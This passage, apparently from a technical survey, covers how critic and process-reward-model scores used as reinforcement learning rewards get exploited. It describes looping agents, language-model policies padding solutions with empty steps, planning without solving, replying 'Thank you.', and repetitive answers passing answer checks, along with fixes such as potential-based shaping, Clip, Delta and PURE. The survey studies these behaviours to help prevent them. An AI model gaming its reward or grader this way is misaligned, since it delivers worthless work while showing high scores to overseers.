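A critic like the one in RELC scores the quality of text without comparing a prediction with an outcome. Unlike a bonus for prediction error, which attracts an agent to a noisy television, it gives random words no reward for being unpredictable.

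A critic can still be random in another way, because a language model that samples its verdict may score the same text differently each time. Such a score is q + ε, where q is the text's average score and ε is an error that averages zero. Training optimizes expected reward, which is q. A curiosity bonus, by contrast, squares the error, so deviations in both directions add to the reward. Suppose a critic always gives one solution step 0.6, and gives an ambiguous step 0 or 1 with equal probability. The ambiguous step averages 0.5, so the policy should learn to prefer the step that scores 0.6. The RELC experiment with rewards on random tokens is consistent with this, since the policy learned no more than it did without a critic.

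The random errors stop cancelling if the developer treats high and low scores differently. If training keeps only the highest-scoring of several answers, an ambiguous answer that happened to get a 1 beats one that reliably gets 0.6. Replacing negative scores with zero has a similar effect, since an error that is +1 or −1 with equal probability then averages 0.5 instead of 0. A bonus for text on which the critic is uncertain would directly recreate the noisy-TV problem. In ordinary training, random errors mainly make the updates less accurate, and group normalization can make this worse. But if a critic consistently overrates a certain kind of text, repetition does not average the error away.

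This reasoning is based on arithmetic, not a training run. A direct test would let the policy choose between two kinds of text with the same average critic score, one scored consistently and the other erratically, and measure whether the policy drifts toward the erratic kind.

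## Rewards that can be collected again and again

A bonus can trap an agent even without any randomness. An agent that can return to a rewarded situation, or create another like it, can collect the same bonus many times without getting closer to its goal. Agents in games and simulations have done this by moving in circles, and language models by writing steps that add nothing to a solution.

### Riding in circles

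Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Because an untrained agent almost never arrives, they also rewarded it for riding toward the goal. Adding rewards to guide learning is known as reward shaping. They did not penalize the agent for riding away, so it could collect the reward again on every lap, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. Circles of a certain radius are also very stable on a bicycle, which made them easy to keep up. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the agent as circling the goal instead, but the flaw in the reward is the same.

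Suppose the agent earns 1 for each meter it gets closer to a distant goal. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 meters, it gets 60 meters closer during half of each lap and 60 meters farther away during the other half. Each lap earns 60 if there is no penalty for moving away, but 0 if the agent loses 1 for each meter it gets farther from the goal.

A deep reinforcement learning agent found a similar loop in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent circled in a lagoon and repeatedly knocked over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

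*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from finishing the race to circling. The agent trained on the game's score alone, with no separate reward for finishing, so the case is closer to a critic used as the sole reward than to a critic added to a task reward.

### When a loop beats the goal

A loop becomes attractive when its net reward is positive, meaning that the rewards collected on one lap exceed the penalties. Suppose a lap takes k steps and pays a net bonus b at its start. With a discount factor γ, circling forever is worth

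b + γᵏb + γ²ᵏb + … = b / (1 − γᵏ)

With γ = 0.99, a ten-step lap that gives a reward of 0.1 is worth about 1.05 if repeated forever, slightly more than an immediate reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Without discounting, repeating a lap with any positive reward outweighs any fixed goal reward if the episode is long enough. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent can get a higher return by delaying it.

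A language model that only writes text can collect a reward again by writing another step much like the last one, if the critic gives both steps a positive score. It can't return to an earlier state, because every token makes the text longer, so the problem arises when an extra step has a positive net reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) identifies the same problem in rewards that language models designed for other agents. Repeated per-step bonuses can favor longer episodes or delay their end. A one-time milestone bonus can't accumulate this way, although it can still change which route the agent prefers.

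### Empty steps in mathematics

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed this failure in language model training. (They are a different group from the one behind IMAGINE.) Their policy was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which they trained with PPO to solve mathematics problems and tested on the MATH benchmark. They added the scores of a process reward model to a reward for the correct answer, so the critic was a bonus in the same sense as in RELC. The reward for a solution was

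α · (sum of the step scores) + reward for a correct answer

minus a KL penalty. They set α to 1, the reward for a correct answer to 5, and the coefficient of the KL penalty to 0.1.

The team labeled the PRM's training data with the cruder completion rule, which counts a step as correct if a larger, 7-billion-parameter model solves the question from there at least once in eight attempts. This rule may have contributed to the problem, because an empty step does not stop the larger model from solving the question and so can easily be labeled correct.

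Solutions grew much longer during training and contained many more steps. The policy's accuracy on the MATH test problems fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after one pass through the training questions. A policy trained on the correct-answer reward alone reached 30.6%. The team reports the result after the first pass because accuracy fell further in later passes.

One sample solution shows what the policy had learned. The problem was to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, and so on. The solution began with "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which name stages of a solution without carrying them out. The PRM gave these steps 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. Much later, the solution included steps that consisted of the word "ready", the word "nothing" or an emoji, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The return was 146.42, which implies roughly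 140 steps or more, since no step can score more than 1 and a correct answer adds only 5.

The low scores near the end indicate that the PRM distinguished empty steps from useful ones. But even the empty steps had positive scores, so adding another one always raised the total.

Gao and colleagues also measured this incentive without any training. They took a correct solution to a math problem and altered it in three ways. One version added meaningless lines such as "Step done." and "Step end." to the end, another repeated a middle step, and the last repeated the sentence that states the answer. When the return was the plain sum of step scores, the first two versions earned far higher returns than the original solution.

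Two common remedies for long outputs, dividing the scores by the number of steps and subtracting a penalty for each step, did not reliably help. With either one, a repetitive solution could still score higher than the original. Averaging removes the direct reward for length, but a solution can raise its average by repeating a step that scores well.

### How padding outweighs a correct answer

Suppose a PRM gives a sound step 0.9 and an empty step 0.13, the score that "nothing" received. Let a correct answer earn 1, and compare a three-step solution with longer ones:

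| Solution | Sum of step scores | Correct-answer reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sound steps, correct answer | 2.70 | 1 | 3.70 |
| 3 sound steps and 27 empty ones, wrong answer | 6.21 | 0 | 6.21 |
| 3 sound steps and 27 empty ones, correct answer | 6.21 | 1 | 7.21 |
| 30 steps that each score 0.9, wrong answer | 27.00 | 0 | 27.00 |

The 27 empty steps add 3.51, more than three times the reward for a correct answer. Gao and colleagues used a reward of 5 for a correct answer, which 27 empty steps would not exceed. The policy would need 39 of them, or only six steps that each score 0.9. A larger task reward therefore raises the number of extra steps the policy needs but does not remove the incentive to write them.

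The accuracy shown in the table probably fell because differences in length came to dominate the training signal. The policy could have padded its solutions and still solved the problems, since a correct answer is rewarded more than a wrong one for the same steps. But when returns differ by dozens of points because of the number of steps, a difference of 5 for the right answer has little influence on the updates.

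Gao and colleagues tried normalizing the step scores, as in DeepSeekMath. This delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five.

### Potential-based shaping

The bicycle arithmetic suggests a repair. If losing ground costs exactly as much as gaining it earns, a loop pays nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that gives every state a number, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent then receives the extra reward

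F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. With discounting, the sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so do the terms for every other intermediate state. A sum that cancels in this way is said to telescope. Only the ends remain:

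γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of the final state is zero, the shaped return is the original return minus Φ(s₀). The policy does not choose its starting state, so this subtraction is the same for every policy and their ranking does not change. Likewise, from any later state s, shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the return after each available action, so the best action remains the best.

Suppose an agent can reach a goal worth 1 in three moves, from the start to A, from A to B, and from B to the goal. Let γ be 0.9 and let the potentials be 0.2 at the start, 0.5 at A, 0.8 at B and 0 at the goal. The agent can also take a detour, going back from A to the start once before continuing.

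| Move | Shaped reward | Discounted, direct route | Discounted, with detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| A back to start | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.32 | – | −0.288 |
| Start to A again | 0.25 | – | 0.203 |
| A to B | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 | 0.198 | 0.160 |
| B to goal | 1 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.162 | 0.131 |
| Total | | 0.610 | 0.456 |

Without shaping, the direct route is worth 0.9² = 0.81 and the detour 0.9⁴ = 0.656. Shaping lowers both values by exactly 0.2, the potential of the start. The agent still receives an early reward for reaching A, but it loses that reward when it leaves in the wrong direction.

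Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an extra reward without this form can make a worse policy optimal in some environments. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to such rewards. Whether such a reward does harm depends on the environment.

### The conditions

The potential must depend on the state. This is easy to satisfy for a language model, because any critic that scores partial solutions can supply the potential. The critic doesn't have to be accurate, since a potential that rates bad partial solutions highly still leaves the best policies unchanged.

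The discount factor in F must match the one used in the return, or the terms will not cancel. Language model training often sets γ = 1, which makes F the change in the critic's score.

In episodes that end, the final state must have a potential of zero. It is easy to violate this condition by accident, because a critic will score finished answers as well as unfinished ones. Suppose a critic on a ten-point scale gives the question alone 5, a finished correct solution 4 and a polished wrong one 9. With a task reward of 1 for a correct solution and γ = 1, the correct solution earns 1 + 4 − 5 = 0 and the wrong one earns 0 + 9 − 5 = 4. If the designer sets the final potential to zero, they earn −4 and −5, so the correct solution leads by 1, as it does under the task reward alone.

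Recent papers differ on whether to change the potential during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes, and uses it to justify improving the potential throughout training. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly when the potential and the policy change together.

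The two positions are compatible if the designer subtracts the same number when the agent leaves a state that was added when it entered. Suppose γ = 1 and a state's potential is 0.5 when the agent enters and 0.7 when it leaves. If the designer subtracts the new potential, the agent gains 0.5 and loses 0.7, so the terms do not cancel. They cancel automatically if a developer scores each complete answer with a single version of the critic. Retraining the critic between batches can still cause trouble, because a value function that has learned from the old scores will be out of date.

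### Learning speed and faulty task rewards

The theorem concerns which policies are best, not how quickly an agent finds them. Ng and colleagues report that well-chosen potentials can speed up learning substantially, but a poor potential can slow it down.

Some algorithms learn a Q-value for each action, which estimates the return that follows from it. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that adding shaping rewards leads to the same updates as starting these Q-values at the potential of each state. Shaping therefore acts as an initial estimate of which states are good. An accurate estimate reduces the experience the agent needs, but the agent has to correct a mistaken one, and training may stop before it does.

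The best potential for a state is the return the best policy would obtain from it. If transitions are deterministic, this potential makes the shaped reward 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. Knowing these returns would require having already solved the task, so a critic can only approximate them.

PPO does not learn Q-values in this way, but it has a related limit. Exact shaping lowers both the return after an action and the baseline by Φ(s), so with a perfect value function the advantage does not change. Shaping can help only while the value function is inaccurate.

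The theorem also implies that potential-based shaping keeps any flaws in the original reward. In CoastRunners, adding a potential-based bonus would not have changed the best policy, which was to circle in the lagoon. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a learned shaping term to a reward model trained on human preferences. If this term has the potential form, the language model has the same incentive as before to produce text that exploits the reward model.

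### Why GRPO complicates the guarantee

If each answer in a GRPO group receives one total reward, exact shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from every reward. The group average falls by the same amount, so the advantages don't change and the critic has no effect, good or bad, on what the policy learns.

Developers have to treat steps individually to use step scores, and normalization can then undo the cancellation. Suppose two answers to a question have two and five steps, and the shaping rewards in each add up to −0.5. The average over all seven steps is about −0.14. Subtracting this average from every step raises the two-step answer's total to about −0.21 and the five-step answer's to about +0.21. The totals were equal before normalization, but now the longer answer scores higher. If the average were positive, the shorter answer would score higher.

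Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of this gap but does not remove it. The PRM variant of GRPO in DeepSeekMath normalizes step scores in this way before summing them, so the theorem would not apply even if the scores had the potential form.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two changes to the step scores. In the formulas below, r(k) is the PRM's score after step k and K is the number of steps. Their Clip mechanism replaces the score with

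min(r(k) − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. Steps that score above η receive 0, and all other steps receive a negative reward. With η = 0.5, a step that scores 0.9 receives 0 and an empty step that scores 0.13 receives −0.37. Twenty-seven empty steps then cost about 10 instead of earning 3.51.

Clip is not potential-based, and it introduces its own bias toward writing fewer steps, because no step can receive a positive reward and each one risks a penalty. If the PRM mistakenly gave 0.13 to each of 14 necessary steps, the penalties would total 5.18, more than the reward of 5 for a correct answer.

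The Delta mechanism uses differences between neighboring scores:

- r(k) − r(k+1) for steps before the second-to-last (k < K − 1)
- r(K − 1) for the second-to-last step
- 0 for the last step

The rewards from step k to the end telescope to r(k), so the total for the whole solution is r(1), the score of the first step. Since a PRM's score is at most 1, padding cannot raise this total above 1.

This resembles potential-based shaping but differs in direction and timing. For example, the first three steps of a four-step solution might score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. In the potential-based version, γ = 1 and Φ is the PRM's score, with Φ = 0.5 for the question alone and Φ = 0 for the finished solution.

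| Step | Delta reward | Delta, sum to the end | Potential reward | Potential, sum to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Reversing the signs of the potential rewards, moving them up one row and dropping the first one gives exactly the Delta rewards. The shift changes what the policy learns because it changes the sum of the rewards from step 2 onward. Under potential-based shaping, that sum is −0.9, which was fixed before the policy wrote step 2. Under Delta, it is 0.8, the score of step 2. Delta therefore teaches the policy to write steps that the PRM rates highly, whereas with an exact potential, only the task reward determines which steps are preferred.

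PPO reinforces each token according to the rewards that come after it. This is normally sound, because a token can't affect earlier rewards. Under Delta it can, since the reward for step 1 includes the negative of step 2's score. PPO leaves out that term when it updates step 2. If it used the total return instead, the PRM would influence only the first step.

Delta can therefore change which policy is best, but its effect is limited. With the weights Gao and colleagues used, a difference of 1 in the step score can outweigh at most a 20-percentage-point difference in the chance of a correct answer.

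The formula also leaves a small incentive to delay the final answer. Once the policy has found the correct answer, stating it as the last step gives a return of 5. Writing one more step that scores 0.9 before stating the answer gives that extra step a return of 5.9. This could not show up in the tests with repeated text because they compared total returns, which Delta keeps bounded. Applying Clip before Delta removes the incentive, since an extra step then receives at most 0 from the critic.

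### How well the repairs worked

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH. "Greedy" means the model always chose the most probable token, and "sampled" means it drew tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Training reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With an outcome reward model | 30.57% | 27.12% |
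| With PRM scores, after one pass | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| With PRM scores and Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With PRM scores and Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With PRM scores, Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Both mechanisms prevented the collapse, but their benefit over the correct-answer reward alone was much smaller. Combining them raised greedy accuracy by 0.86 percentage points. With 5,000 test problems in MATH, each accuracy score has a standard error of about 0.65 points from chance alone.

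Results on other models make a small benefit more credible. The team compared the combination with the correct-answer reward alone on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Sampled accuracy on MATH was higher with the combination for all six, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Greedy accuracy was higher for five and lower for one, with an average gain of about 0.4 points. Most of the improvement from training therefore came from the correct-answer reward, and the repairs mainly changed the critic from harmful to slightly helpful.

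There are other ways to reduce the incentive to collect a reward repeatedly. One is to use the lowest step score as the reward instead of the sum, so that an extra step can never raise the reward. Another, used in Motif, is to reduce the bonus when the same event recurs.

### Critic scores as potentials in 2026

Several recent methods present a critic's scores as potentials, but their guarantees differ. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) meets the conditions exactly, because its potential is a bounded function of the history before each action, with a matching discount factor and a final value of zero. The proof shows that the best actions at every turn are the same as under the outcome reward alone. As with any exact potential, this holds even if the critic's scores are poor.

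*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the theory as a model for good step rewards. In its idealized version, the potential rises as a proof proceeds without errors and collapses at the first mistake. The real system does not know the true value of a partial proof, so the paper states that it offers no formal guarantee.

*TACO* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, probes the agent's state at two points and rewards the change in the outcome score. The paper also treats the theorem as an argument for soundness and not as a guarantee for the complete method, because the probe only approximates the value of the state and GRPO normalizes the rewards for the whole group. If the method adds only the difference Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) and no later reward subtracts Φ(s₂), the agent can still gain from reaching a state that the probe overrates.

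*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims that its reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It scores the quality of a model's reasoning, treats the score as a potential and sets the score of the question to zero. The shaping rewards for a complete answer then add up to the score of the finished response. The 1999 proof doesn't cover this case because it requires a final potential of zero, which would make the sum zero as well. The reward is therefore an ordinary bonus for responses that the critic scores highly. Repetition alone can't increase this bonus, because the policy receives the score only once. But the policy can still raise the bonus by writing padding or polished errors if the critic scores the resulting text higher.

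## Text that scores well without solving the task

Removing the reward for extra steps doesn't stop a policy from writing text that the critic overrates. A critic learns from examples, so its scores are most reliable on text like those examples. Reinforcement learning then shifts the policy's writing toward whatever scores highest, even if the score is wrong. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy gets high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

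### How training finds a critic's errors

Suppose a critic scores a policy's solutions from 0 to 1. It correctly gives ordinary solutions 0.3. One solution in a thousand is of an unusual kind that is worth 0, but the critic gives it 0.9. This flaw adds only 0.0009 to the critic's average error, so a test on the policy's normal output would hardly reveal it.

If a developer now trains the policy on this score with a KL penalty, the best policy under that objective is

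π(text) ∝ π_ref(text) · exp(score / β)

where π_ref is the reference model and β is the coefficient of the penalty. The worthless solutions score 0.6 more than the others, so they become exp(0.6/β) times as likely relative to them:

| Policy | Share of worthless solutions | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Best policy with β = 0.1 | 29% | 0.47 | 0.21 |
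| Best policy with β = 0.05 | 99.4% | 0.90 | 0.002 |

The critic is the same in all three rows. Its average error grows because the policy produces more of the kind of text that the critic scores wrongly.

Training may never reach this optimum, because it can only reinforce answers the policy has already written. But with 64 answers per question, as in DeepSeekMath, about 6% of the groups would contain a worthless solution from the start. If the other 63 answers score 0.3, GRPO gives that solution an advantage of +7.9.

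Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on its preferences, optimized policies against these imperfect copies, and tracked both the gold score and the score being optimized. As a policy moved away from the reference model, its gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then fell.

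Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the useful amount of optimization depends on the reward model's training data. In their simplified model, the true reward of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that no policy can then gain more than

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the KL divergence from the reference model, M is the number of comparisons between answers in the training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further drift from the reference model cannot raise this limit. More data raises it slowly. With p = 0.5, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 41%.

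In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, this square-root-of-logarithm form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. The experiments scored whole answers, so they do not show how many labels a step-level critic needs.

### Errors that do not fade

A novelty bonus shrinks with each visit, but a frozen critic's error adds the same amount to the reward every time. If a count bonus starts at 0.6 and a critic overrates one kind of text by 0.6, then over 10,000 visits the bonus adds about 119 to the total reward and the critic's error adds 6,000. An agent drawn to a useless room by a count bonus will eventually find better rewards elsewhere. A policy that has found the critic's error has no such reason to stop, unless the developer retrains the critic or another part of the reward outweighs the error.

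GRPO's group average does not solve this problem. When every answer in a group contains the overrated text, the average includes the error, so no answer gains an advantage from it. But if one answer did not contain that text, it would score below average, and training would discourage it.

### High scores on unsolved problems

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested what a policy learns when a process reward model is its only source of reward in *Reward Under Attack*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for high school students.

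The experiment used two PRMs. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance of success after each step, and the reward was its score for the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, and the reward was its lowest step score. Neither reward adds up scores, so the policy could not gain by collecting the same reward many times.

With the Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or roughly one of the exam's 30 problems. Tiwari and colleagues describe the resulting solutions as elaborate but flawed.

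With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mathematical error, so a critic that only checks for errors would not penalize it.

The team had also tested how PRMs respond to edited solutions. Inserting an invented assumption lowered the Qwen PRM's score by 0.78 on average, compared with 0.15 for a larger, 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. Although the Qwen PRM detected this kind of fault much better, the policy trained on it collapsed completely. Tests on edited solutions can't show whether a PRM gives high scores to text that contains no solution.

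Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's answers to AIME 2025 problems, which the policy had not trained on, to find out what the Skywork PRM had rewarded. Rephrasing changes the wording but keeps the mathematics, so a score that reflects the reasoning should stay the same.

| Answers | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
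| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of this gain, so the team attributes 43% of the gain (0.169 / 0.395) to style. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, because rewording a wrong solution can leave both its elaborate content and its errors in place.

In the tests on edited solutions, rephrasing lowered the larger Skywork PRM's score by only 0.02 on average. This suggests that the trained policy had adopted wording that raised the smaller PRM's score in particular. Rephrasing the untrained policy's answers too would have strengthened the comparison, because new wording may affect the two PRMs' scores differently.

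Reward hacking was especially likely in this experiment. The policy was small and the problems were far beyond its ability, so it had little chance of raising its score by solving them. It also had no task reward to lose. The experiment shows that both critics can be exploited, but not that a capable policy would give up correct answers to exploit them.

Adding a correct-answer reward might have helped only a little on problems this hard. If a policy is correct on 4% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer 72% of the time. In those groups, the critic's scores alone would still determine which answers to reinforce.

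### Why summed scores taught planning

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking on problems that their policies could often solve. They trained their own PRM on PRM800K, a dataset of solution steps that people had marked as right or wrong. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, the PRM scored 57.5 out of 100, slightly above the previous best of 56.5.

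The team first trained policies the usual way, reinforcing each step according to the sum of the scores from that step to the end. One of their examples is a nine-step answer to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps set out a plan, and the other six carry it out with several mistakes.

| Step | PRM score | Sum of scores to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 |
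| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 4 (solution) | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| 5 (solution) | −0.53 | −1.07 |

Training on these sums makes the plan more likely and the solution less likely. Step 4 scored 0.90, but training discourages it too because of the errors that follow it. The policy eventually learned to plan without solving. Given a trigonometry problem, it wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to use, but never substituted the numbers or gave an answer.

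The PRM scored whether each step was correct, but the developers wanted progress toward an answer. A sensible plan contains no error, so the high scores for planning steps were not necessarily wrong. Planning carries little risk of a low score, while any calculation could contain a mistake.

Training with summed scores collapsed at step 25, even with a correct-answer reward for a tenth of the problems. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to around 30%, compared with 39.5% before reinforcement learning.

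### Crediting the worst step

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a minimum in a method they call PURE (Process Supervised Reinforcement Learning). If r₁, …, r_n are the step scores and w is the step with the lowest one, the return from step t is

- G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w
- G_t = 0 if t > w

Suppose a four-step solution goes wrong at the third step:

| Step | PRM score | Return with a sum | Return with PURE |
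|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Summing the step scores rewards the first two steps even though the solution fails. PURE penalizes everything up to the mistake and ignores what comes after it. It also doesn't reward padding. Its disadvantage is that it penalizes sound steps before a mistake as much as the mistake itself, which loses some of the precision that step scores are meant to provide.

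In practice, the team approximates the minimum by giving each score a weight:

r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ exp(−r_j/T)

The algorithm then adds up the weighted scores as usual. The lowest score gets the largest weight, and a smaller T makes the weights more unequal. With T = 0.1, the value the team used, the third step in the example stays at −0.6 and the other three scores shrink to almost zero.

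Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 problems from the MATH dataset. The first received only PRM scores as its reward, the second received only a correct-answer reward, and the third received PRM scores on every problem and a correct-answer reward on only about 800 of them. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | PRM only | Correct answer only | PRM and 10% correct-answer rewards |
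|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The PRM alone did about as well as the correct-answer reward, and on MATH-500 it reached the same accuracy in around 30% of the training steps. The mixture did best on all three models, but on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4.5 points of its 5-point advantage over the correct-answer reward come from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The gains on the other two models are spread more evenly across benchmarks.

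These figures come from the best version of each model saved during training, so they show what PURE can reach if the developer stops training in time. When PRM scores were the only reward, reward hacking appeared in every experiment, beginning at step 270 in the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run.

### Answers with one step or none

Planning without solving was the first of three kinds of reward hacking that Cheng and colleagues observed. In the second, the policy learned to write its entire solution as a single step by leaving out the blank lines that the PRM treated as boundaries between steps.

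The cause was the team's initial baseline, which subtracted the average step score of the other answers from each step's score. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step solution loses 1.0 and a one-step solution loses 0.1, even if the two are otherwise equally good. The team fixed this by spreading the baseline over tokens, using the same maximum length for every answer. A developer who checked only the PRM would have missed this fault, because it came from how the algorithm processed the scores.

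The third kind was the most common when the PRM was the only reward. The policy replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM scores each step using only the question and the text so far, so the score doesn't reflect whether anything follows. A polite remark may be harmless at the start of a solution, but it doesn't solve the task if nothing comes after it.

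Scoring a reply by its lowest step score probably encourages the policy to write a single harmless sentence instead of a full solution, because each new step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. Tiwari and colleagues' Qwen run used this scoring and ended with a single harmless sentence. Summing the step scores instead encourages a policy to add steps.

In the main PURE experiment, correct-answer rewards on 10% of the problems prevented this failure, and training stayed about as stable as with correct-answer rewards alone. One likely reason is that a problem's text doesn't indicate whether the developer will check the answer. A policy that learns to reply "Thank you." will therefore also do so on problems with known answers, and lose reward there.

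The task reward lost by giving empty replies can still be smaller than the critic's error. Suppose the PRM scores an empty reply 0.4 higher than an honest attempt, and the policy solves 70% of the problems. If correct answers earn a task reward of 1 on only a tenth of all problems, empty replies lose an average of 0.07 in task reward but gain 0.4 from the critic. The experiment shows that checking a small share of answers can keep training stable for several hundred steps, but given this arithmetic, stability isn't guaranteed in longer runs or with larger critic errors.

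### Repetition that passed the answer check

The correct-answer reward can also reinforce bad text because it checks only the final answer. Cheng and colleagues found this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture of rewards with the PRM scores doubled. For the first 360 steps, all the long, repetitive answers were wrong, and training remained stable. At step 361, the policy began to produce long, highly repetitive answers that the rule accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five updates, at step 365.

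Long answers may have made this worse, since an accepted answer with thousands of repeated tokens reinforces repetition at thousands of positions. The PRM could have penalized the repetition, but its training data contained no such patterns.

The team tried giving these answers a reward of 0 whenever an automatic test found too much repetition. This barely helped, because the policy began to repeat itself in different words, which the test could not detect.

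This differs from the reward hacking described above, in which a policy that replies "Thank you." keeps receiving a high score from the critic. Here, a few misleading examples pushed the policy into a behavior that soon stopped earning reward, and both rewards and accuracy dropped sharply.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a policy that wrote critiques of other models' answers and was rewarded partly for how closely its critiques matched human ones. Late in training, the policy repeated identical critiques, which raised this part of the reward while the outcome reward fell. In response, the researchers instructed the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

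### Missing steps without a faulty critic

A disappearing step count does not by itself show that a policy is exploiting its critic. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on difficult mathematics problems, using a copy of the model as the critic. The critic compared the policy's work with a reference solution that the policy could not see.

In one version of the method, the critic scored the solution at each heading, and the policy earned reward for improvements in the score from one heading to the next. Before training, 98.3% of answers contained at least one heading mark that separated the steps. After training, a large share had only one step or none.

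This resembles the one-step answers in PURE, but Xiang and colleagues trace it mainly to a length limit, which gave any answer longer than 16,384 tokens a reward of 0. Answers grew longer during training until they reached the limit, then their length fell sharply. Without this penalty, the number of steps remained much more varied.

The comparison is not fully controlled, because the run without the penalty used a different model, a version of Qwen3-4B with thinking mode turned off. The comparison makes the length limit a plausible cause, but the critic could also have contributed.

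The accuracy results are another reason to doubt that the critic was at fault. The policy's accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 51.5% to 57.5% during this stage of training, and reached 63.4% after further training on correct answers alone. By contrast, near-empty answers coincided with a drop in accuracy in the experiments with PURE and those by Tiwari and colleagues.

Missing steps can still weaken the training signal. The method scores each step by how much it improves on the previous one, so a single-step answer has no previous step to be compared with. The policy then gets no information from the critic about which parts of the answer were useful.

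### Critics that are harder to exploit

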